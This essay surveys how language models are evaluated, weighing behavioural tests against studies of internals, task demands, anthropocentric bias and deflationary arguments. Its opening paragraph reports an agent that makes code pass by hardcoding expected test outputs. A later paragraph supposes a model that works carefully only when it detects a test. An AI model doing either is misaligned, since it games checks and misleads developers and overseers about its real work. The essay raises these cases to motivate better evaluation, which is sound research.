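Cherep, Singh and Maes make a similar point about agents in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026). Two agents might each change a faulty program so that it passes all the developer's tests. One writes in the expected answers for the failing cases, while the other fixes the underlying error. They get the same score, but anyone who reads the resulting code can see the difference.

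Let M be the score and φ the property of interest, such as an agent's strategy. If M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement of what the agents do that differs whenever φ differs, such as the size of a code edit or the change in a shopping agent's choice when the tester alters a price. In one study, a very simple controller that ignored its sensors was competitive at moving simulated robots with controllers trained by far more elaborate methods. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the elaborate controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working.

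Cherep and colleagues regard work on model internals as complementary to behavioural tests. Researchers can use behavioural tests to find a pattern worth explaining, then use internal methods to investigate how the system produces it.

A broad index of benchmarks can hide differences between language models in the same way. Two models could tie on such an index, yet one could score well below the other when a research group gives both of them tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, against the standard it expects of its employees. The graders might also notice that the weaker model usually submits its first attempt without trying to improve it.

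In this imagined case, a better behavioural test separates the two models and also reveals something about how they work. The grades alone can't show whether the weaker model lacks a capacity that the other has, or has it but uses it less often. That difference may not matter to someone choosing a model for this kind of work.

### What a mechanism is for

The argument that behaviour has to come first owes a lot to a dispute in neuroscience. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues complained in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that their field had become very good at recording neurons and switching them on and off, but now treated careful study of behaviour as an afterthought. They cited Marr's remark that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. Someone who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can ask useful questions about feathers.

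The most detailed example is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field it generates. When two of these fish meet and their fields have the same frequency, they change frequency to avoid jamming each other. Researchers traced the circuit for this response from sensory input to movement. In experiments on these fish, researchers typically applied distortions across the whole body.

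Later researchers tracked the hunting fish in three dimensions and computed the signals that reached their brains. This work showed that prey distorts only a small patch of the field, and that the fish treat a distortion across the whole body as communication from another fish. When experimenters then applied small, local distortions, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier signals had not revealed. The earlier work was sound, but it could not have explained hunting because nobody had yet looked closely at how the fish hunt.

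Researchers can have complete access to a system and still fail to work out how it works. Krakauer and colleagues discuss an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running three classic video games. They could record from any transistor or disable it, much as researchers can with the weights of an open model. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, yet none of the methods came close to recovering its basic cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. The "behaviour" in the experiment was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. Krakauer and colleagues think an engineer would have done better to start from what the chip must do for someone to play the game.

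Research on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, has drawn a related criticism. Some researchers inferred from this firing that the watching monkey understands the other's intention, without separate behavioural evidence that it understood anything. A researcher who finds a feature in a language model, labels it "belief" and concludes that the model has beliefs would likewise be relying on internal evidence alone.

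These arguments support studying behaviour first and then the mechanism behind it. Krakauer and colleagues want experiments on neurons to come next, to test what causes the behaviour. Good work on model internals already follows this order. Pîslar and colleagues, for example, confirmed that GPT-2 Small could add three numbers without error before they investigated which intermediate sums it stored.

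Some neuroscientists reject the idea that behaviour should be studied before mechanism. György Buzsáki argues that concepts should come from studying the brain, whereas psychologists bring theirs to it from outside. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that he is too pessimistic about relating psychological concepts to the brain. Buzsáki's worry has some force for language models, whose operations may not fit categories that psychologists devised for people. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, raises the different difficulty that adaptable species such as rodents and humans may have no definable natural behaviour to start from. The natural behaviour of a chatbot that people use for poetry, tax returns and programming seems at least as hard to define.

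### Friedman and Duede's programme

Drawing on Krakauer and colleagues, Friedman and Duede answer this difficulty by treating conversation, broadly understood, as a language model's environment. The model's behaviour is the moves it makes in that conversation, including text and calls to software tools. They describe four ways to vary the environment. Researchers can alter the weights through further training or change the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. They can change the prompt, from its word order to whether it asks for information or tries to persuade. They can also give the model different tools, or change the contents of its context window, which is the earlier conversation it can draw on.

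One argument for using varied behavioural tests is that a single internal finding can fit several psychological descriptions. A barrister may proceed as if her client were innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Unlike belief, it depends on the practical situation. A probe that uses a model's activations to classify a statement as true can't easily distinguish acceptance from belief. Researchers might be able to distinguish them by changing what is at stake and checking whether the model still treats the statement as true.

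Friedman and Duede find a similar ambiguity in research on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. The model can settle on "hat" as the last word of a line while "cat" still influences how it writes the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the internal state lacks the commitment of a human intention. But people often carry out one plan while keeping another open, so the same finding could be a sign of sensible planning. Friedman and Duede think researchers would need to see how the model behaves in a wider range of situations to decide between these interpretations.

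Geng and colleagues ran an experiment that used no internal evidence. They asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then read documents, did research or debated the issue. Afterwards, their stated views had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted accordingly. Anyone who deploys a model for long conversations can use this result without deciding whether the model believes anything.

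The tests should be severe, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed if it were false. A thousand three-digit sums are not a severe test of the claim that a model has a general method of adding, because a model that had memorised the answers would also pass. Random ten-digit sums are a severe test if the alternative explanation is memorisation, but not if it is a program that fails only on long runs of carries, which are rare in random sums. Testers therefore need to say which alternatives they have in mind when they call a test severe.

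Friedman and Duede concede that success in one context need not carry over to another. They welcome the slow progress this implies, because people are deploying the technology widely and should not go beyond the evidence. The drawback is that their method supports narrower claims than "the model can add".

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show how much a behavioural test can establish, even about a mental concept such as belief. They asked whether an observer can predict what a model will do by assuming that it holds a degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

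The model received sixteen separate prompts for each case. Three asked for probabilities, such as the chance that the patient had the disease. The other thirteen asked for decisions, and twelve of these presented the same choices in three different ways. One prompt might tell the model to order the test if the probability of disease was above 20%. Another might state that missing a case was four times as bad as testing a healthy patient. A third might offer a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Someone who puts the probability of disease at *p* and wants the best average result should take the bet if 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which again means that *p* is above 20%.

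Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number per case from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. With the best models, the method also worked well on domains and ways of framing the choice that were not used to fit it, and inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

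The weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet. The strongest models responded in largely the same way to all three versions. This provides some of the evidence that Friedman and Duede ask for, because a state that stays the same when the stakes change looks more like belief than acceptance. However, the stakes were only described in a prompt.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A model might work out the risk afresh from the patient's record at each prompt, and its answers would agree because the record was the same. That would count as belief on the view that having a belief just is being predictable in this way. Someone who thinks a belief must be an internal state that guides many decisions would still want to find that state. Smolin and Wilder take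 no side, but point out that their method specifies a behaviour for which researchers could then seek the mechanism.

### The imagined grammar module

Cappelen and Dever think even a thorough search inside a model could mislead. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with the complete rules of grammar, of the kind the linguist Noam Chomsky might propose. In ordinary conversation she takes a remembered sentence and swaps a few words, without using the module. When her brain has spare capacity, it sends some of these sentences to the module, which corrects the shortcuts that produced any ungrammatical ones.

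A scientist who recorded the speaker's brain while she talked would find only the shortcuts. According to Cappelen and Dever, she is still following the rules of grammar, because the rules have shaped her shortcuts and set the standard for what counts as a mistake. They add that the module that corrects her doesn't have to be in her head. A linguist could do the same job, and so could a community whose shared practice follows the rules. In that case, no search of her brain would find the rules. So researchers who fail to find the steps of an argument in a model can't conclude that it isn't reasoning.

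This is a good argument against one hasty inference, but it rests on a generous view of what it takes to follow a rule. Benny also met an outside standard well enough to pass his tests, but it would be strange to say he was following the correct rules all along. Cappelen and Dever could answer that nobody had corrected his rules thoroughly enough. The argument then depends on how closely the shortcuts agree with the rules, and researchers would have to find that out by testing the shortcuts or examining how they work.

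One argument that internal evidence isn't sufficient uses the example of a network that recognises animals. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates some part of the network, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that the network identifies dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers were the ones who called it a snout. Likewise, if a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever someone thought of Aristotle, nobody would conclude that the person was thinking about Argentina.

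The objection is strongest against labels that rest only on such pictures. It is weaker when researchers swap activations and the answer to a sum changes exactly as their hypothesis predicted, because the hypothesis links the internal state to particular numbers in the input and to their effect on the output. Cappelen and Dever allow that a reliable causal link might give an image its meaning, and that internal findings could support conclusions about thought if combined with a philosophical argument. They establish that internal evidence needs interpreting, which is also true of test scores.

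### Mechanisms that pass the same tests

Any finite set of behavioural tests is consistent with several mechanisms, which is the standard objection to relying on behaviour. But experiments on internals are finite too. If researchers swap part of a model's internal state between two sums, the result may fit the hypothesis that the model stores *a* + *b* and fit *b* + *c* equally well, until they choose a pair of sums that distinguishes the two. In both kinds of research, the remedy is to find cases where the rival hypotheses predict different results and test those.

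Researchers can often say what a system can do without knowing which mechanism it uses. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds in the dark, and Krakauer and colleagues report that their brains do it with different algorithms. Researchers could truthfully say that both animals had this ability before they knew the algorithms differed. If two mechanisms would give the same answer to every sum, someone can claim that a system adds reliably without knowing which one it uses, but may need to know before claiming that it understands addition or adds as people do.

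The objection is stronger when the mechanisms give the same answers on the tests but different answers later, as with the program that fails on long carries. Testers who can't think of the rival mechanism have no reason to try the sum that would expose it. They can still ask a wider range of questions, or keep checking the system's answers once it is in use.

Friedman and Duede mention a harder case, in which a system changes its behaviour when it detects that someone is observing it. A model that works carefully only when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises, and adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal the problem. The testers would have to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use, or find the part of the model that distinguishes the two.

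## The case for combining both, and why failures mislead too

A model that works carefully only when it recognises a test will pass without deserving to, like a student who cheats. A student who knows the subject can also fail because of nerves. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people, but Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers who test language models almost always allow only for undeserved passes. These researchers ask whether a model had memorised the answer when it gets a sum right, but tend to conclude that it can't add when it gets the sum wrong.

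Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the motive is reasonable, since people do credit chatbots with human abilities on weak evidence. But a bias against models doesn't cancel a bias in their favour. On their view, successes and failures both count as evidence, though later findings can overturn either, so researchers should combine careful behavioural tests with studies of the mechanism in both cases.

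### Failures with an outside cause

Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of reading every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the capacity a test is meant to measure. They argue that the idea applies even to a network, which cannot get nervous and presumably has no separate faculties of memory and attention that could disrupt one another. Explaining how any system does something, they say, means picking out a few causes and assuming that the rest will stay as they are. If the rest change, the system can fail even though the part that explains its successes is intact.

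Animals and people can fail a test of an ability they have. An animal may ignore a mark it sees on its face in a mirror because the mark doesn't bother it. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. A pupil may fail to do a sum in her head but do it at once on paper. Similarly, a language model may fail because the test requires something awkward, because mechanisms inside the network interfere with each other, or because the model can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers.

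### Asking about grammar

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 models on pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and it had to answer 1 or 2. In the other, they only checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models generally scored better on the second version, though the difference tended to shrink as models got larger. Two families of models did little better than chance when asked which sentence was more grammatical.

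Asking a model to tell good sentences from bad ones also requires it to interpret an instruction and answer in a set format, which are separate abilities. Hu and Frank add that removing such demands makes a test purer, but not necessarily easier. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into stories or pictures adds demands unrelated to arithmetic.

*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) takes the opposite view of failed judgements. It found that ChatGPT-4 was better than people at accepting grammatical sentences but worse at rejecting ungrammatical ones, and treated the errors as a sign that the model had not encoded the rules behind the sentences it accepted. That inference is premature if asking for a judgement can itself lower the score. It is stronger if knowing a grammar includes being able to say which sentences break it, because the question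 then tests part of that knowledge.

Models have changed a good deal since these experiments. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used both methods to test agreement between subjects and verbs in 101 languages. These are average scores for four models that had been through the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

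| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 79% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 76% | 82% |

The extra training cut Gemma 4's score on the probability comparison, the supposedly purer measure, from 86% to 76%, so it now scores higher on grammar when asked directly. Before that training, it scored 84% when asked, although *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) had described models without such training as apparently incapable of explicit judgements. Which method adds the unwanted demand therefore depends on the model, and Chen and Jumelet recommend reporting results from several methods.

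### Instructions for people, none for models

"The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one subject and verb (*man* and *holds*) nested inside another (*keys* and *are*). Many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting central to human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2 for this ability. The models made few errors on the inner verb when it came straight after its subject, as in "the man holds". With three more words in between, they did worse than chance on one type of sentence, in which the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. In an earlier experiment, people had also found long nested sentences difficult but had stayed above chance.

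Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes how Lampinen put two example sentences before each test item and gave the items to two versions of a model called Chinchilla. With these examples, the version with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and the one with 70 billion beat them on almost every nested structure. Both improved further with eight examples, and they also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced.

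Both versions of Chinchilla are larger than any GPT-2 model, so we can't attribute all of the improvement on Lakretz's results to the examples. The gain from two examples to eight is better evidence that examples help, because the model stayed the same. The people had at least as much help as the models given two examples, because their instructions contained more information than two sentences do. This holds even if the examples taught the models the rule instead of telling them what the task was.

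Models have since overcome the original failure. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that people averaged only 28.3% on a set of deliberately difficult sentences. Models had relatively more trouble with sentences that invite a wrong first reading than with nested ones. When people fail on nested sentences, linguists usually blame limited memory, not the lack of a grammar. The same reasoning should apply to a model's failures, provided that someone can name the limit and test for it.

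### Answering at once

A model could be asked to find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of rearrangements. The obvious way is to work through the list and track the order after every move. A model that must answer immediately has only as many processing stages as it has layers, however long the list is. If it may write down the order after each move, it runs again for every token it writes and can build on earlier results.

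In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) turned this idea into a theorem about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Under widely held assumptions in the theory of computation, no transformer that answers immediately can solve certain step-by-step problems at every length, whatever its weights. Some transformers can solve them if the number of steps they write out may grow in proportion to the length of the input.

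He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small networks on a problem much like the one with the cups. The networks that wrote out their steps solved it at every length tested. When the researchers erased the steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They also erased the working of larger reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the working did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the working did.

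The effect also appears on ordinary exam questions. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 500 multiple-choice questions, interrupted its reasoning at different points and made it answer. It got 50.4% right with no written reasoning, 70.8% after up to 2,048 tokens and 76.6% after up to 8,192. Substituting reasoning from a different question lowered its accuracy by about 18 points, so the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

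A model can work through steps without putting them into words. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for some glow sticks "because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it ranked "jars" higher, but after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

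It is debatable whether a limit on steps lies outside the capacity. A model that writes out its working does the work itself, unlike one that passes its sums to a calculator. It seems right to say that such a model can follow the cups, but wrong to say that it can do so without writing out the steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, and a particular model may still write the wrong steps. Someone who blames a model's failure on the lack of working therefore has to let it write some and see whether it succeeds.

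### Letters the model never receives

In 2024, chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two *r*'s. This didn't prove that they couldn't count, though many people took it that way, because a model receives text as tokens rather than letters. If "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", the model can count the *p*'s only if it has learned how "appiness" is spelled.

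A tester can check whether spelling or counting caused the mistake by typing the word with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, spelling was the obstacle. Newer models often avoid the mistake by spelling the word out before they count. Whether the failure is evidence against a model depends on the claim being tested. Tokens are an outside obstacle if the claim is that the model can count, but not if the claim is that it knows how words are spelled. In other tests, counting can be the outside obstacle, as one side argues in a dispute over letter analogies in a scrambled alphabet.

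### A sound mechanism with a rival

A model may also contain a mechanism that would give the right answer and another that overrides it. Suppose one part of a network carries correctly and raises the probability of "85" as the answer to 47 + 38, while a rough rule elsewhere omits the carry and raises the probability of "75". If the rough rule has the stronger effect, the model answers "75", as it would if it had never learned to carry. Millière and Rathkopf's real examples come from small networks, including one whose memorised answers kept interfering with its results after it had formed a general procedure.

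A tester might get a hint of this from the model's probabilities, if "85" came a close second. To establish it, a researcher would have to find the rough rule and disable it. Even then, it would be generous to say that the model can add, because the rough rule, unlike a student's passing anxiety, is a lasting part of the model and will spoil its answers in ordinary use too. It would be more accurate to say that the model contains a mechanism for adding but doesn't reliably add.

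### Methods that people don't use

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", affects how researchers judge successes. It is the assumption that a model lacks the real capacity if it gets the right answers by a method people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking instead how general and robust the method is. An algorithm that works for new sums is competence even if people don't add that way, but a table of memorised sums isn't, because it is no help with sums outside the table.

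Nested sentences are a real example. Lappin attributes the models' advantage partly to their perfect access to the earlier text, which people have to hold in a limited memory. The models' way of finding the right verb is therefore unlike the human one, but it would be odd to count that against them, since it works on sentences that confuse people.

One objection is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that models learn from what people write, so human thought is the natural standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human thought, but they treat human capacities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions a model must meet. If adding required neurons by definition, no silicon machine could add, whatever experiments showed. They therefore compare the algorithms that people and models use, not their hardware.

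Their test of generality doesn't specify how general a method must be, and applying it requires some behavioural evidence. Researchers find out whether a method extends to new sums partly by testing the model on new sums. Knowing the algorithm gives them a reason to expect success on the sums they haven't tried. The charge of chauvinism also doesn't apply to someone who claims only that a model doesn't add *as people do*.

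### Revising the definition along the way

A researcher looking for the mechanism behind a capacity needs some idea of what the capacity is, and what she finds may change that idea. Millière and Rathkopf accept this circularity. They recommend that researchers repeatedly revise tasks, definitions of capacities and accounts of mechanisms in light of one another, to find the combination that predicts and explains the most. They think researchers might end up with a list of machine capacities that have no human counterparts.

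Researchers have already had to rethink how they test models' grammar more than once. Hu and Frank's results gave them a reason to separate recognising good grammar from answering questions about it. But probability later proved to be an imperfect measure of grammar too. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on its grammar. For example, people probably write the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" more often than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Tests that compare loosely matched sentences may therefore underestimate what a model knows.

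Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a separate record of grammar in the activations. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies. On English sentences that people had judged, the probe was better than probabilities at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It was worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests it had picked up something closer to grammar than to likelihood. Although the probe was trained only on English, it also did better than probabilities on most of the tests in six other languages.

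This is a reason to treat grammar and likelihood as two things a model tracks and to design tests that separate them. Wang and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the model uses the record, so they haven't yet shown that the record affects which words the model produces.

### Which excuses to accept

Someone defending the claim that a model has a capacity could excuse any failure if there were enough auxiliary factors to blame. Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a task demand is informal. Millière and Rathkopf offer two conditions: the demand must actually lower performance, and it must be independent of the capacity. The defender should also have to predict where performance will recover, and removing the demand should then restore it.

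The horse Clever Hans shows why recovery alone is too weak to prove that a failure hid a real ability. Hans failed when he wore blinders, and his owner could have said that they upset him. Taking them off did restore his performance. But if distress were the reason, Hans should also have succeeded without blinders when the questioner didn't know the answer, and he didn't. The blinders had blocked the cue he relied on. Removing them gave that cue back, whereas a legitimate fix removes an obstacle without supplying any part of the capacity.

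When a prompt improves a model's performance, it can be hard to tell whether it removed an obstacle or supplied some of the answer. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, against a program that decides whether to inspect. Good players anticipate the inspector. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1 to predict the inspector's move first, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level, and it predicted better than chance. It looks as if GPT-4.1 had an ability that the ordinary prompt left unused. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved with the same prompt, from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were worse than chance, so its higher payoff is not evidence that it could already anticipate the inspector. GPT-5, a newer model that reasons before it answers,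 matched people without the special prompt.

In the 36 languages with the least text on the web, the largest models in Chen and Jumelet's study scored only 61% to 66% after extra training when the researchers compared probabilities, where chance is 50%. This method doesn't involve asking the models questions, so difficulty with being questioned can't explain the low scores. Putting a short sentence in the same language before each item helped most in these languages, but across all 101 languages it added only about two points on average. Until someone finds a better fix, the most likely explanation is that the models know little of the grammar.

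Millière and Rathkopf call looking inside the model the most direct way to check an excuse for a failure, and they consider such work essential for correcting the bias. But much of their own evidence suggests that a better experiment is often enough. Lampinen added example sentences, Hu and Frank changed the measure, and other researchers let models write more steps, all without examining a circuit. He and colleagues could even use the fixed number of layers, which is part of a network's design rather than its trained state, to predict where removing the steps would make a model fail.

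Internal evidence is necessary when nobody can remove the obstacle from outside the model, as with the rough rule that overrides a sound procedure. It would also help with Gemma 4. Extra training lowered the model's probability scores, and Chen and Jumelet can't determine why because the developer hasn't published its methods. Researchers could use a probe to check whether the activations still distinguish correct agreement from incorrect, and an intervention to check whether the model still uses that distinction when it predicts a verb.

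## When a simpler explanation defeats a claim

Anyone who excuses a model's failure should name the obstacle and show that removing it restores the performance. Explaining away a success should take as much work, but people often offer only a phrase, such as "it memorised the answers" or "it only predicts the next word". These are deflationary explanations, which account for a success without assuming that the model has the capacity in question. Some of them defeat the claim that the model has that capacity, but others don't, even if they are true.

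Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) analyse two sceptical strategies in *Deflating Deflationism*. They think it reasonable to treat something that converses coherently at length as having a mind until someone finds a reason not to. Grzankowski was less generous when he argued, writing alone, that researchers must look inside the model. One way to give a reason, which they call the robustness strategy, is to show that a model's success doesn't carry over to similar tasks. The other is to appeal to the model's origins, meaning its training or the process that produces its answers.

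### Successes that don't carry over

A tutor concludes from a student's good marks that the student understands arithmetic. The student then does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the student cheated, or perhaps the tutor kept reusing questions and the student learned the answers by heart. Applied to a model, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model has capacity C, it should succeed reliably on every type of task for which C is enough.
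2. The model fails on a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has C, since C no longer explains its successes best.

How much a failure should lower confidence depends on how often someone with the capacity would fail in the same way. Suppose the tutor starts out thinking the student is equally likely to understand arithmetic or to have memorised answers, and expects 95% of memorisers to fail the other instructors' tests. If only 5% of students who understand arithmetic would fail them, a failure cuts the tutor's confidence that the student understands from 50% to 5%. If the tests use an unfamiliar notation that would defeat half of the students who understand, confidence falls only to about 34%. The auxiliary factors described in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* weaken the inference in the same way.

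A sceptic also has to decide how strictly to define the capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues use belief as their example. People usually feel discomfort when evidence contradicts what they believe. If belief requires this discomfort, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, however well it keeps track of facts. On a very loose definition, even a chess computer has beliefs. Similarly, a model that fails on Roman numerals has failed at adding only if "adding" covers every notation. The failure doesn't contradict the narrower claim that the model can add ordinary decimal numbers.

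It is also hard to say how new a test must be. If a model has read the story of Maxi and the chocolate, changing the names doesn't make it a new story. But a test that resembled nothing in the training text would be stricter than the tests people face, since practice and familiar wording help them too. Grzankowski and colleagues think sceptics should ideally be able to say how much novelty is enough, but they admit that the question is murky.

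Their other objection is that people also make systematic errors. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early or small models made the same mistake. Models have also got an altered version of an old riddle wrong. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon won't operate on the injured boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died.

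Nobody concludes from the ark question that people can't reason, and Grzankowski and colleagues suggest similar caution about the riddle. They offer the comparison as suggestive, not as proof. It works for an isolated error by a model that usually succeeds, especially if the model corrects itself once someone points to the changed word, but it offers little defense of a model that gets most of a tester's variations wrong.

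### Arguments from a model's origins

An argument from origins may say that a capacity is superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour. Or it may say that the capacity is excluded, because the model lacks something that the capacity requires. Either kind can appeal to training or to mechanism, which gives four forms:

| | The capacity is superfluous | The capacity is excluded |
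|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model's reports of feelings are no evidence of feelings, because it learned from text full of such reports. | A model that writes coherently doesn't understand language, because it never learned by working out what a speaker meant. |
| **Mechanism** | A model that seems to assert things needs no beliefs, because next-word prediction accounts for its assertions. | A model that avoids "painful" moves in a game feels no pain, because pain requires a body and the model only multiplies matrices. |

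An argument that a language model can't have some capacity needs a premise about what the capacity requires, and evidence that the model lacks it. Both are hard to get. Cognitive scientists still disagree about whether experience requires a body. Facts about a chatbot's training also don't show that it can't work out what people mean. Developers usually train a chatbot further against a second model that estimates which answers people prefer, and the chatbot could have learned to represent its readers' intentions in the process.

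Some arguments of this kind succeed. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they can accurately judge how an object would look if rotated, a task that other people do with imagery. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that we say they do the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery. A mechanism can therefore rule out a capacity when the capacity's name refers to a particular way of doing things, as "mental imagery" does. "Adding" is less specific about method, unless the speaker means adding as people do.

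A sceptic who wants to show that a capacity is superfluous has to meet two conditions, which Grzankowski and colleagues call Competition and Better Explanation. Competition requires that accepting the sceptic's explanation of the behaviour means rejecting the explanation that uses the capacity. Better Explanation requires that the sceptic's explanation be better, for example because it assumes less and predicts just as much.

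### The redescription fallacy

"It only multiplies matrices" describes most of what the hardware does, but it usually fails Competition. A network could multiply matrices either to look up falling times in a table or to compute them from a formula, so the description can't show that it looks them up rather than computing them. Shevlin makes the point with Marr's levels, since an account of the steps a system takes complements an account of the problem it solves. Someone who thinks the two compete would also have to stop explaining people's actions by their beliefs once neuroscientists had described the neurons, or else say why the argument applies only to models.

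The explanation that a model "only predicts the next word" fails for a similar reason. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to supply the conclusion of an argument, and to continue "47 + 38 =", it has to supply a sum. Predicting the next word well across a large body of text includes many such tasks, and the explanation does not establish how a model does them or whether it has learned from the examples to reason.

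The phrase "just next token predictors" also does badly on Better Explanation. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict the next word, so this can't be why the first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't help with whisking an egg. Next-word prediction fits every output equally well, so it gives no reason to expect one over another.

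In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner named this mistake the redescription fallacy, which is denying that a system has some capacity merely because its operations can be described in simpler terms. By this reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing. Their 2026 survey identifies two errors in the argument that a language model lacks a capacity because it only predicts the next word. One is ignoring the later training that shapes a chatbot for other purposes. The other is mistaking the training objective for a full description of what the system does.

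In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) use a joke to illustrate the confusion between what a system was optimized for and what it can do. If language models are just next-token predictors because they were trained to predict the next token, then we are "just next-child producers" because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. The three researchers concede that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than any collection of text, so evolution could have produced capacities that prediction does not. But that is a hypothesis to investigate, and calling a model "just" a predictor is not evidence for it.

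Later training may give a model a new purpose, but that purpose does not settle which capacities the model has. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare a chatbot to Play-Doh, which began as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it as a toy. They argue that a model developers have optimised for giving advice is likewise more than a next-word predictor. Even if giving advice is the model's purpose, it could do so by reciting advice it had memorised.

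A simple description of a model can defeat the claim that the model has a capacity if someone also shows that no system fitting the description could have it. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows this for transformers that must answer immediately, by identifying problems they cannot solve.

### Two explanations that can succeed

The simplest case is training-data contamination, where the training text contained the test questions or something very close to them. A model that recited an answer didn't work it out on that occasion, so recitation and problem-solving are competing explanations for a correct answer. Recitation is often the better one, because networks can memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned huge sets of randomly labelled examples, which had no pattern to find and so could only be memorised.

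A model's size limits how much it can memorise, however. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares Llama 3.1 70B, at about 140 gigabytes, with a training text of perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is some 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it can't hold a full copy, but it can easily hold a few thousand famous test questions. Memorisation may therefore be a very good explanation of a model's score on one test, even though it is a poor explanation of what models do in general.

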